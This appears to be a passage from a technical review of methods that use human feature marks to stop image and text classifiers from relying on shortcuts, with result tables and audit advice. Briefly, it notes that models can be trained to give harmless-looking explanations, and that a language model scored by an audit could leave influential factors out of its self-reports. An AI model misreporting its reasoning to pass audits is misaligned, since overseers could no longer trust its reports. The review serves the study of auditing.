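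With any of these methods, not just CDEP, a rise in accuracy after training with masks doesn't show that the masks caused it. Training with arbitrary masks is an easy way to check. RRR and counterexamples pass this test on both datasets. RBR fails it because arbitrary masks lowered its accuracy, apparently by making some training runs collapse to guessing.

In the table, half masks worked nearly as well as correct ones for RRR on the digits, but counterexamples lost most of their benefit on both datasets. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless describe half masks as nearly as good for all methods. A counterexample made from a half mask still contains half of the square, from which a model can predict the label just as well as from the whole square. Oddly, HINT gained 21 points on the clothing photographs when the masks marked half of each garment and nothing when they marked the whole garment.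 Its failure with full masks can't simply mean that rewarding the right region never works, and the study doesn't explain it.

### How many masks, and when

In Friedrich and colleagues' study, RRR needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images, similar to the 50 pictures in the 2017 experiment. In each dataset, the cue looks much the same in every image, so a few examples may be enough to teach a network to ignore it. A cue that varies more would probably need more masks.

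Developers often discover a shortcut only after they have trained a model. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data, until the networks relied heavily on the squares, and then switched each method on. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, so anyone who stopped the correction early would have thought the method had failed.

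In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues tested how methods perform when masks are scarce, using decoy digits and skin images with a planted coloured patch. When they removed training images along with their masks, RRR lost much of its worst-group accuracy, while their own method, Cert-R4, lost less than 10%. When they kept all the images and removed only masks, RRR and IBP-Ex got worse quickly, while Cert-R4 stayed accurate until no masks were left.

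The second comparison is not entirely fair, because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in the same proportion as they removed masks. Their runs with fixed weight decay had shown that, on the digits, weight decay affects most methods far more than the share of masks does. RRR and IBP-Ex may therefore have declined because of the weaker weight decay, not the missing masks. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on the digits, so this change could not hurt it.

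They also damaged the masks in four ways: shrinking them, enlarging them, shifting them slightly and moving them elsewhere. Shrinking made little difference to R4. Enlarging did the most harm, because a mask that is too big also suppresses core features. An annotator who is unsure where a cue ends should therefore draw the mask too small rather than too big, at least for a penalty like R4 or RRR. The half-mask results above suggest the opposite for counterexamples.

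Misplaced masks hurt less than enlarged ones, even though they give the wrong location for the cue. Ghitu and colleagues think that high gradients in the wrongly marked regions partly offset the error. The result may also mean that some of R4's benefit, like CDEP's, doesn't depend on where the mask is. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than the quantity. The results for enlarged masks fit this conclusion, but the comparison of quantities is too confounded by weight decay to settle it.

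### Harder digits and real leaves

Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST because all the methods had done about equally well on the original. One half of each image contains the digit and the other half is a coloured area, with their positions swapped at random. The coloured half indicates the correct label in the training images, but always indicates a different digit in the validation and test images. They also used the sugar beet photographs and, like Schramowski and colleagues, gave the test images a uniform background. Ghitu and colleagues later used the same plant data, but their digit images had small patches in the corners.

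Each cell in the table below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The groups are the labels, so the worst group is the digit or leaf condition that the network recognises least well.

| Method | Digits, Heo | Digits, Ghitu | Plants, Heo | Plants, Ghitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 / 10.5 | 63.9 / 22.4 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 70.8 / 52.5 |
| RRR | 72.5 / 46.2 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 74.5 / 64.8 |
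| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | – | 67.9 / 54.2 | – |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5 / 19.5 | – | 76.3 / 64.5 | – |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 / 51.4 | – | 79.8 / 78.5 | – |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1 / 47.6 | 89.7 / 83.7 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.8 / 72.4 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 96.9 / 95.8 | – | 79.4 / 76.7 | – |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 96.9 / 95.0 | 93.1 / 88.1 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 76.5 / 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | – | 93.3 / 88.9 | – | 67.2 / 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | – | 93.5 / 89.5 | – | 79.6 / 79.2 |
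| Cert-R4 | – | 97.0 / 94.7 | – | 82.7 / 82.3 |

On Heo and colleagues' digits, no single method got worst-group accuracy much above 50%, but combining changed inputs with the gradient penalty raised it to about 95%. The combination needs both parts. Worst-group accuracy fell to 57.2% when they cut the weight of the gradient penalty from 1 to 0.0001, and to 30.0% when they limited the input changes to 0.1 instead of 3.

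They also tried penalising integrated gradients, which in theory should catch a cue that plain gradients miss. Average accuracy was 26.7%, far below RRR's 72.5%. However, they report a separate search over weight decay only for RRR, so the gap may partly reflect that search. RRR's own figure is also in some doubt, because a table of settings in the same paper gives its best result as 64.1% on average and 28.1% for the worst group. The main results list exactly those numbers for Group DRO, a method that uses group labels instead of masks, so one of the entries is probably a mistake.

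In Heo and colleagues' runs on the plant dataset, training on changed inputs clearly beat RRR. Ghitu and colleagues rank Cert-R4 first, with a worst-group accuracy of 82.3% against 76.0% for IBP-Ex with RRR. But Heo and colleagues had reported 80.1% for that combination on the same dataset, so much of Cert-R4's lead could come from how each team trained the older method. In Ghitu and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs was 1.1 points for Cert-R4, but 20.6 for RRR and 29.2 for Rand-R4.

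A uniform background is also an easy test. When Heo and colleagues added strong noise to the background instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with ordinary training, 34.8% with RRR and 50.8% with PGD-Ex and RRR together, and even the best of these networks still depended on the background.

### Natural cues in ImageNet

In Salient ImageNet, nobody planted the cues, and there are no matching photographs without them. Researchers therefore add noise to one region at a time and compare the results. Let $a_C$ be the accuracy when the noise falls outside the core region, $a_S$ the accuracy when it falls outside the spurious region, and $\bar{a}$ their average. Relative core sensitivity is

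$$\text{RCS} = 100 \times \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap at that average accuracy. If $a_C$ is 90% and $a_S$ is 70%, the average is 80%, the largest possible gap is 40 points, and RCS is 50. A higher value means the network depends more on core regions.

Both teams started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used six classes, among them gorillas and dragonflies.

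| Method | Accuracy, Heo | RCS, Heo | Accuracy, Ghitu | RCS, Ghitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 47.9 | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| RRR | 88.3% | 52.5 | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| PGD-Ex | 93.8% | 58.7 | – | – |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 94.6% | 65.0 | – | – |
| Rand-R4 | – | – | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | – | – | 99.1% | 68.5 |

RRR lowered accuracy by several points in both studies and did little for core sensitivity. Methods that go beyond the training input itself achieved more and lowered accuracy less. Both experiments were small, though. Heo and colleagues had about 600 images in total and used a quarter of them for testing. Ghitu and colleagues' accuracy figures are all consistent with a test set of 112 images, where one photograph changes accuracy by 0.9 points. Ghitu and colleagues also don't report how much results varied between runs on this dataset.

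### One name for several datasets

Four studies report results on "Decoy MNIST", and their figures for ordinary training range from 15% to 79%.

| | Ross | Friedrich | Ghitu | Heo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Small square in a corner | Small square in a corner | Small patch in a corner | Half of the image |
| Cue in test images | Random | Random | Random | Signals another digit |
| Network | Two small hidden layers | Convolutional | One hidden layer of 512 units | Several layers of 512 units |
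| Ordinary training | 55% | 79% | 64% | 15% |
| RRR | About 96% | 99% | 92% | 73% |

Heo and colleagues' figures are low partly because their cue is much larger. It also always signals the wrong digit in testing, so a network that used only the cue would score 0% instead of 10%. The other three studies used nearly the same cue and still differ by up to 24 points, so the network and its training must matter too. CDEP's accuracy was 97.1% in one study and 14.5% in another, mostly because the tests differed.

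Comparing methods across papers requires at least the same network's accuracy on data without the cue. With that accuracy, one could calculate how much of the lost accuracy each method recovers, as with the clothing photographs above. Heo and colleagues and Ghitu and colleagues do not report that accuracy for their digits.

### The limits of planted cues

Planted cues can be harder to remove than natural ones because they can predict the label perfectly. Every training image in Decoy MNIST has a square that reveals the label, while real data often include some examples that contradict the shortcut, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. A method that works against a perfect cue should remove a weaker one more easily.

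These experiments are easier in most other respects. Each has a single cue with sharp edges, and the program that draws the cue also supplies a perfect mask of it. The researchers also have data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, and Friedrich et al. and Heo et al. used such data to choose their settings. The pneumonia team had none of these advantages and could only suspect which features were shortcuts.

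These datasets also don't show what happens when a model has several shortcuts to choose from. Ghitu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's reliance on some shortcuts can make it rely more on others. Ghitu and colleagues argue that this is mainly a problem of finding the cues and drawing the masks, and that their method should work once the masks are complete. They may be right, but an experiment that starts with complete masks can't show how often people would produce them.

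## Models that satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut

A correction can fail even when the masks are complete. A model can bring the explanation penalty close to zero and still rely on a shortcut. This can happen because the attribution method misses the dependence, because training changes only the explanation it penalises, or because the model switches to a cue that nobody marked. Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to the annotations, which can make a failed correction look successful.

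### Attributions that miss the dependence

The input gradient can be zero at every training example while the output depends entirely on a tag, as with the S-shaped curve above. Methods that hide parts of the input have blind spots too. Suppose a tag covers two patches of a photograph. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the patches are visible and 0 when they are hidden, and let the model's output be

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\, a + b).$$

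Hiding either patch alone leaves the output at 1, so a method that hides one patch at a time gives each a score of zero. The input gradient is also zero. But hiding both patches moves the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with an untagged baseline would give each patch a score of ½.

Attributions can also highlight a cue that the model doesn't use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In some training sets, they gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many the network then assigned to the cue's class. They considered the network reliant on the cue if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer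 than 10% did.

They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the knee X-rays, input-gradient maps scored 0.51 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.42 for the one that did not. On the dog photographs, the network that did not rely on the tag scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the tag. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

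Explanatory interactive learning depends on people noticing cues they did not expect. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unexpected cue by computing heat maps only for images without it, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their results for the tag are slightly more encouraging, because for three of the four methods the maps of the flawed and sound networks were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42). But a developer usually has no sound network for comparison, and a difference between two maps would not identify the tag.

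They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 to 5. People who saw no explanations gave the flawed classifier a median of 4. The median was 3 among people who saw heat maps, concept scores or lists of influential training images. That is hardly a rejection, since some groups also gave the sound classifier a 3. The median fell to 2 only among people who saw concept scores, which measure reliance on a feature the user names, and knew which cues to look for.

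*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more favourable view that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. But it too compares models that rely on a cue with models that don't, so its result doesn't help a developer who has only one model.

### Training that changes only the penalised explanation

A transformer can satisfy a penalty on its top layer's attention by mixing words in a lower layer. Suppose a review contains a highlighted word with value $m$ and an unmarked word with value $u$. A lower layer adds the two and stores $m + u$ at the highlighted word's position. The top layer gives all its attention to that position and outputs $m + u$. Its attention to the unmarked word is zero, as the annotator wanted, but raising $u$ by 1 still raises the output by 1.

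Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found evidence that trained models do something like this. They trained a transformer called BigBird-RoBERTa to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Annotators had marked relevant words, and the explanation loss measured how far the model's attributions differed from these annotations.

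They guided one of three attribution methods in each model: top-layer attention, which uses only the last layer's attention weights; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers; or input×gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. They then examined every model with all three methods and with two not used in training, ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the layers.

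The table shows the percentage chance that a highlighted word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 50. "Weighted sum" is the usual way of adding an explanation loss to the classification loss. "Hard limit" means training had to bring the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value.

| Guided attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
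|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention, weighted sum | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Input×gradient, weighted sum | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Top-layer attention, hard limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, hard limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
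| Input×gradient, hard limit | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

With the weighted sum, guiding top-layer attention more than doubled that attention's score. ALTI's score rose slightly, and the other three attributions' scores barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues looked at each layer separately and found that only the top one agreed better with the marks, so the lower layers apparently kept using unmarked words.

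Rollout and input×gradient depend on every layer, so a penalty on them is harder to satisfy in this way. But the weighted sum barely changed them. Rollout's explanation loss stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 it could reach when training ignored the labels. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen their settings by classification performance, which favoured weak guidance. Under the hard limit, guiding rollout raised all five attributions, but guiding top-layer attention still had little effect on most of the others.

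They also tested the models on four collections of reviews not used in training. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over 15 runs.

| Guided attribution | Same source | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention, weighted sum | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
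| Input×gradient, weighted sum | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Top-layer attention, hard limit | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, hard limit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input×gradient, hard limit | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The models that improved on new reviews relied on the highlighted words about as much as before. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to having fewer runs that did badly on new data. The models that clearly relied more on those words did worse on every collection.

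This doesn't mean that relying on the right words makes a model fragile. The experiment had no known shortcut, and Zaidan and colleagues had already found that unmarked text in film reviews is informative, so a model that has to ignore it should lose accuracy. The rollout model with the hard limit lost 3.3 points on sentences from the training source and 1.5 to 2.5 points on the new collections, which suggests that it was a worse classifier in general. The input×gradient model, by contrast, lost far more on new reviews than on familiar ones, with large differences between runs. The study covers one pretrained model and one task.

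Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a way to pick the best run without using labels from the new collections. Neither the F1 score on familiar data nor the agreement between attributions and marks predicted how well a run would do on new reviews.

The same pattern appears in images, where LIME still highlighted part of the decoy square after training with RRR. Nobody intended the explanations to mislead in these cases, but developers can also deliberately train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations while it still uses the feature in question.

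### Reliance that moves to an unmarked cue

Suppose the agency that tags horse photographs also gives most of them a thin white border. Let $t$ be 1 for a tag and $b$ be 1 for a border, and suppose the two agree in 95% of the training photographs. A model that relies on the tag might add $2t$ to its score for "horse". When someone marks the tag as irrelevant, training can replace this term with $2b$ with little loss of training accuracy. The gradient on the tag is then zero, and removing the tag doesn't change the score. On photographs from another agency, with neither tag nor border, the model will fail about as often as before.

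Ross and colleagues saw a model switch from the corners to the top row of their small colour pictures. Similarly, the masks Friedrich and colleagues used covered only half of the square, which left the other half available to the model.

Even a complete list of the cues in a dataset may not be enough to keep a model from relying on a spurious one. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) studies systems in which one network selects part of a text and a second predicts the label from the selection. The selection can create a cue that the dataset did not contain. For instance, if the first network tends to select commas only from positive reviews, the second can learn that a comma means "positive", even if commas are equally common in negative reviews. Annotators who had only read the reviews could not have marked that cue.

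### Accuracy gains unrelated to the marks

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. Suppose the answer to questions starting "What colour" is "white" in 80% of the training examples and "brown" in the rest, and these percentages are reversed in the test examples. A model that always answers "white" scores 20% on the test. If training weakens this habit until the model guesses each answer half the time, it scores 50%, still without using the picture.

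Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, suspected that something similar explained the success of two methods that train models with annotations of relevant image regions. The original version of HINT trains a model to rank regions by importance as people do. Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than the most important one does. Both methods had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test questions.

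Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted marks, which pointed to the irrelevant regions, and with random ones.

| Marks | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, new at every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

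Without either method, the model reached 84.0% in training and 40.1% in testing. All the versions in the table gained about 8 or 9 points on the test, and the differences between kinds of marks were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong.

Their explanation is that both methods make the model fit the training answers less well, so it forgets which answers are common. Two results support this. On VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and testing, using human marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. On VQA-CPv2, a penalty that used no marks and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero reached 48.9% when they applied it to 1% of the training data.

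The human marks had some effect on what the models relied on. The most influential region was among the three most relevant in about 30% of HINT's correct answers and about 20% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than with the other marks, but this made no difference to accuracy.

Two later studies found that marks can still help. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone, be unsure when given only irrelevant objects, give irrelevant objects low attributions, and match the marks overall. The table shows accuracy on questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

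| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden, no marks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Here correct marks clearly beat random ones, but partly because random marks made results worse. The fairer comparison is with the better of the two versions without marks, and correct marks beat that by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points. HINT again did no better than training without marks.

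Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a reason earlier tests may have hidden the benefit of visual grounding. These models receive a list of objects from detection software instead of the raw picture, and the software often misses or misidentifies things. In their GQA data, only 30% of training questions had all the relevant objects in the list. If the software misses a cow that the annotation marks as relevant, the mark can end up on a nearby object instead.

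They added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions for which the object list was complete. VisFIS then improved accuracy by 6.3 points over the same model without marks, compared with 1.7 points when trained on the faulty lists. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. Marks that matched both the location and the identity of an object worked better than marks that matched only its location.

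The same changes brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the questions often require common sense and refer less directly to objects in the picture, and the images have much sparser annotations. Marks therefore seem to help when the answer depends on particular objects, the input contains those objects and the marks identify them correctly. These methods all use marks to show what is relevant. Among methods that instead penalise the use of marked cues, RRR passed a similar check with misplaced masks on the planted squares, but CDEP did not.

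### Auditing a corrected model

No test alone can show whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on why the feature correlates with the label. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) therefore uses a table for each suspect feature that lists the result of every test and the assumption behind it. The same kind of table would suit an audit of a corrected model. The audit should include at least an intervention test, a second explainer, a control with random masks, and worst-group accuracy.

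An intervention test changes the cue and measures how the predictions change. It gives the most direct evidence of whether a model relies on the marked cue, especially if the auditor both removes the cue and adds it to images of other classes, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The auditor should record changes in probability as well as in labels, because weaker reliance may not flip many predictions.

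Removing a cue usually means covering it with other pixels, and the model may react to those pixels. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by deleting patches from the input, which transformers allow. However, it deletes one patch at a time, so it would miss the two-patch tag in the earlier example. Once a cue is known, the auditor should remove all of it at once.

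Intervention tests are less useful for finding new spurious cues, because a model should respond to many of the things it sees. In *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), one test flagged objects only by their influence on a driving system. About a third of the flagged objects were spurious (a precision of 0.34), because vehicles that the system should react to also had a large influence.

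Passing an intervention test on one part of the input is also weak evidence about how a model handles the rest. Ying and colleagues measured how stable their models' answers were when irrelevant objects in the picture changed. Across many models, this stability had a correlation of only 0.16 with accuracy on the shifted questions, while accuracy on familiar questions had a correlation of 0.86 with it. A likely reason is that the shift was in the wording of the questions, and the test changed only the pictures.

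The second explainer should work differently from the one used in training. If training used input gradients, for example, LIME or integrated gradients would be a better check than another method that looks only at small changes to the input. The second explainer can still miss what the first one missed, or flag a shortcut the model doesn't use, so the auditor should also check that removing the highlighted features lowers the model's confidence. Ying and colleagues found that, among explanations that did best on such checks, the model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human marks most closely and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. Among explanations that did poorly on the checks, agreement with the marks had essentially no relation to correctness.

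For the control, the developer retrains the model with random masks of the same size and puts the same effort into choosing the penalty strength and weight decay. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the human annotations, the location of those annotations didn't cause the gain. The control can't show whether the model has stopped using the shortcut. Random masks can also do harm, as in the VisFIS experiments, so the developer also needs to train a model without masks for comparison.

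Worst-group accuracy can reveal a switch to an unmarked cue that the intervention test does not detect. In the white border example, removing the tag has no effect, but most horse photographs without a tag also lack the border, so accuracy on that group stays low. Worst-group accuracy will not reveal a cue that is unrelated to the groups, and it is imprecise for small groups. In a group of 25 photographs, each photograph changes accuracy by 4 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the marks, so the control is necessary.

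*UNMASK* (2026) uses similar groups to screen text classifiers for possible shortcuts. It selects training examples that contain a cue but don't have the label the cue suggests, then tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass this screen go on to a more resource-intensive test with altered texts. The screen can't test a cue that is a perfect shortcut, because no examples in the dataset contradict it.

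An auditor who tests only the marked cue or the regions a heat map highlights will miss any shortcut that the annotators and the heat map software missed. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar problem with language models that report which factors influenced an answer. If the auditor uses the report to choose what to check, a model can score better by leaving a factor out. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes this incentive without increasing the total number of checks. An auditor of an image model could likewise run some of the intervention tests on random regions outside the mask.

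## Comparison with methods that need fewer or no feature marks

Explanation penalties need people to mark features, which takes time and, in fields such as medicine, expert knowledge. Many other methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts need less annotation. Some need a box around the object or a sentence naming it. Others need group labels, such as "waterbird on land", for every training example or only for the validation data. A few use only the class labels that ordinary training requires.

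### Waterbirds as a common test

Researchers have tried most of these methods on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The birds come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. Bird and background match in 95% of these images, so the dataset is also known as Waterbirds-95. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A harder version, Waterbirds-100, has no mismatched training images, so a network can predict the training labels from either the bird or the background.

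The background is a strong cue. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a trained model on 1,000 images with the bird covered up. The model was right on 90.6% and 97.3% of images in the two groups where bird and background match, but on only 30.3% and 34.5% in the other two. Covering the background instead raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% without retraining, but lowered accuracy in the matching groups from about 98% to 89%.

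### Guidance by boxes

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, replaced masks with bounding boxes. An annotator draws a rectangle around the object, and training rewards the model for keeping its attributions inside. Let $R_d$ be 1 for a pixel inside the box and 0 for a pixel outside, and let $a_d^+$ be the pixel's attribution with negative values set to zero. The energy loss is

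$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = -\frac{\sum_d R_d\, a_d^+}{\sum_d a_d^+}.$$

The fraction is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If 60% falls inside, the loss is −0.6, and training can lower the loss by moving more attribution into the box.

A rectangle around a bird also contains some background. A loss that compares the heat map with the box pixel by pixel, as HINT does, pushes attribution into the whole rectangle, including the background. The energy loss doesn't specify where in the box the attribution should go. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, models trained with the energy loss hardly changed, while those trained with a pixel-by-pixel loss got markedly worse.

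The energy loss depends on the share of attribution inside the box, so unlike the RRR loss, it can fall while background attribution stays the same. Suppose attribution is 1 inside the box and 1 outside. Raising the inside value to 9 increases its share from 50% to 90%, although the outside value is still 1. The loss also ignores negative attributions, so it doesn't penalise a model for using the background as evidence against a class.

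A small number of boxes was enough to change the heat maps. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects, boxes for 25 images (1% of the training data) raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images did about as well as boxes for all of them.

The effect on Waterbirds-100 was smaller. With boxes for 1% of the training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, so the network still misclassified over 40% of waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background, with the bird as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. This shows that the method isn't limited to objects in the foreground, though a general smoothing effect could have helped in both tasks.

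Rao and colleagues say that boxes take much less effort to annotate than pixel-accurate masks, but they give no timings. The number of annotated images matters at least as much as the kind of mark. A group label takes only one judgement, but labelling all of Waterbirds takes 4,795 of them, while annotating 1% of the images with boxes takes about 48 boxes. Gaze recordings may take even less effort, since eye-tracking equipment can collect them while people do their normal work.

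Another way to save work is to mark only a small separate dataset. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, did this for photographs of the retina. They cut out lesions that experts had outlined and pasted them onto images of healthy eyes, then pasted healthy tissue onto the same kind of image for comparison. The difference between the two sets gives a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the lesion, and an added loss term keeps the activations close to such directions during training. The main training images need no marks, but experts still have to outline some lesions and decide in advance which concepts are relevant.

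### Guidance by a sentence

In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues reduced the annotation to a piece of text. In their method, GALS, a person describes the task or the classes, for instance by saying that the pictures show birds. A pretrained vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, then maps where the description applies in each image. The classifier trains with an extra loss that steers its spatial attention towards this map.

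One sentence can serve a whole dataset, but the maps are only as good as the vision-language model, which may have shortcuts of its own. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. It may still outline the birds well, since naming a bird and locating it are different tasks, but someone should check the maps before training on them.

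### Group labels for every training example

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, uses no information about where the cue is. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \geq 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's weight. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. At each step it raises the weight of groups with a high loss, then updates the network on the reweighted examples.

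In ordinary training, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the examples, but Group DRO can give them most of the weight. A network that relies on the background misclassifies them, so it has to learn to use other features. However, a large network can also memorise 56 images. Once it fits every training example, all the group losses are close to zero and the group weights no longer matter. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping.

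Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, extract more information from the same group labels. Their method, SCER, compares the network's average internal representation of waterbirds on land with that of waterbirds on water. The difference shows how the network encodes the background. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background shows how it encodes the bird. SCER adds a penalty that makes the final classification depend less on the background difference and more on the bird difference. This resembles an explanation penalty, but SCER uses group labels to locate the cue inside the network, so nobody has to mark pixels.

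### Group labels for validation data only

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds on the observation that a network relying on a shortcut has often learned the core features too. The developer trains the network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the learned features. The developer then fits new weights for that layer on a small set, usually taken from the validation data, with equal numbers of examples from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. Retraining takes little compute because it fits so few weights, but it can't help if the network never learned to recognise the bird.

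Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) uses group labels only to choose its hyperparameters. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second on the same training data with many extra copies of the examples the first model got wrong.

The earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 950 of them with the expected background, shows why this can work. If the first model relies only on the background, it gets the 50 mismatched photographs wrong. If each of these is then repeated 20 times, the second model trains on 950 + 1,000 = 1,950 photographs. Relying on the background gives the right answer for only 49% of them, while relying on the bird still gives the right answer for 90%.

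The same procedure can also create a shortcut. Suppose the bird is easier to learn than the background, and the first model relies on the bird. It gets 100 photographs wrong, perhaps because the birds are small or blurred, and about 95 of these have the expected background. With 20 copies of each, the second model trains on 900 + 2,000 = 2,900 photographs. Relying on the bird now gives the right answer for only 31% of them, compared with 95% for the background, so Just Train Twice pushes the second model towards the background, which the first model ignored.

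The method fails on Waterbirds-100 because relying on the background never causes the first model to make a mistake, so the list of errors contains no mismatched photographs. Any method that looks for shortcuts among a model's errors has this problem when the cue predicts the label perfectly.

### No labels beyond the classes

*AIM* ("Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self-Supervised Masking"; Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to select which parts of the image to use. At several stages of a convolutional network, a small extra network assigns each position in the grid of activations a 1 (keep) or a 0 (discard). Multiplying the activations by these values blocks everything from the discarded positions at that stage. AIM then combines the remaining activations, working from the deepest stage to the shallower ones, and the classifier receives only the result. The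 ordinary classification loss trains the whole system, using a technique that lets gradients pass through the keep-or-discard choices.

For Waterbirds, Alshami and colleagues add the penalty $(r - \tau)^2$, where $r$ is the share of positions kept and $\tau$ is a target that falls from 100% to 35% or 25% during training.

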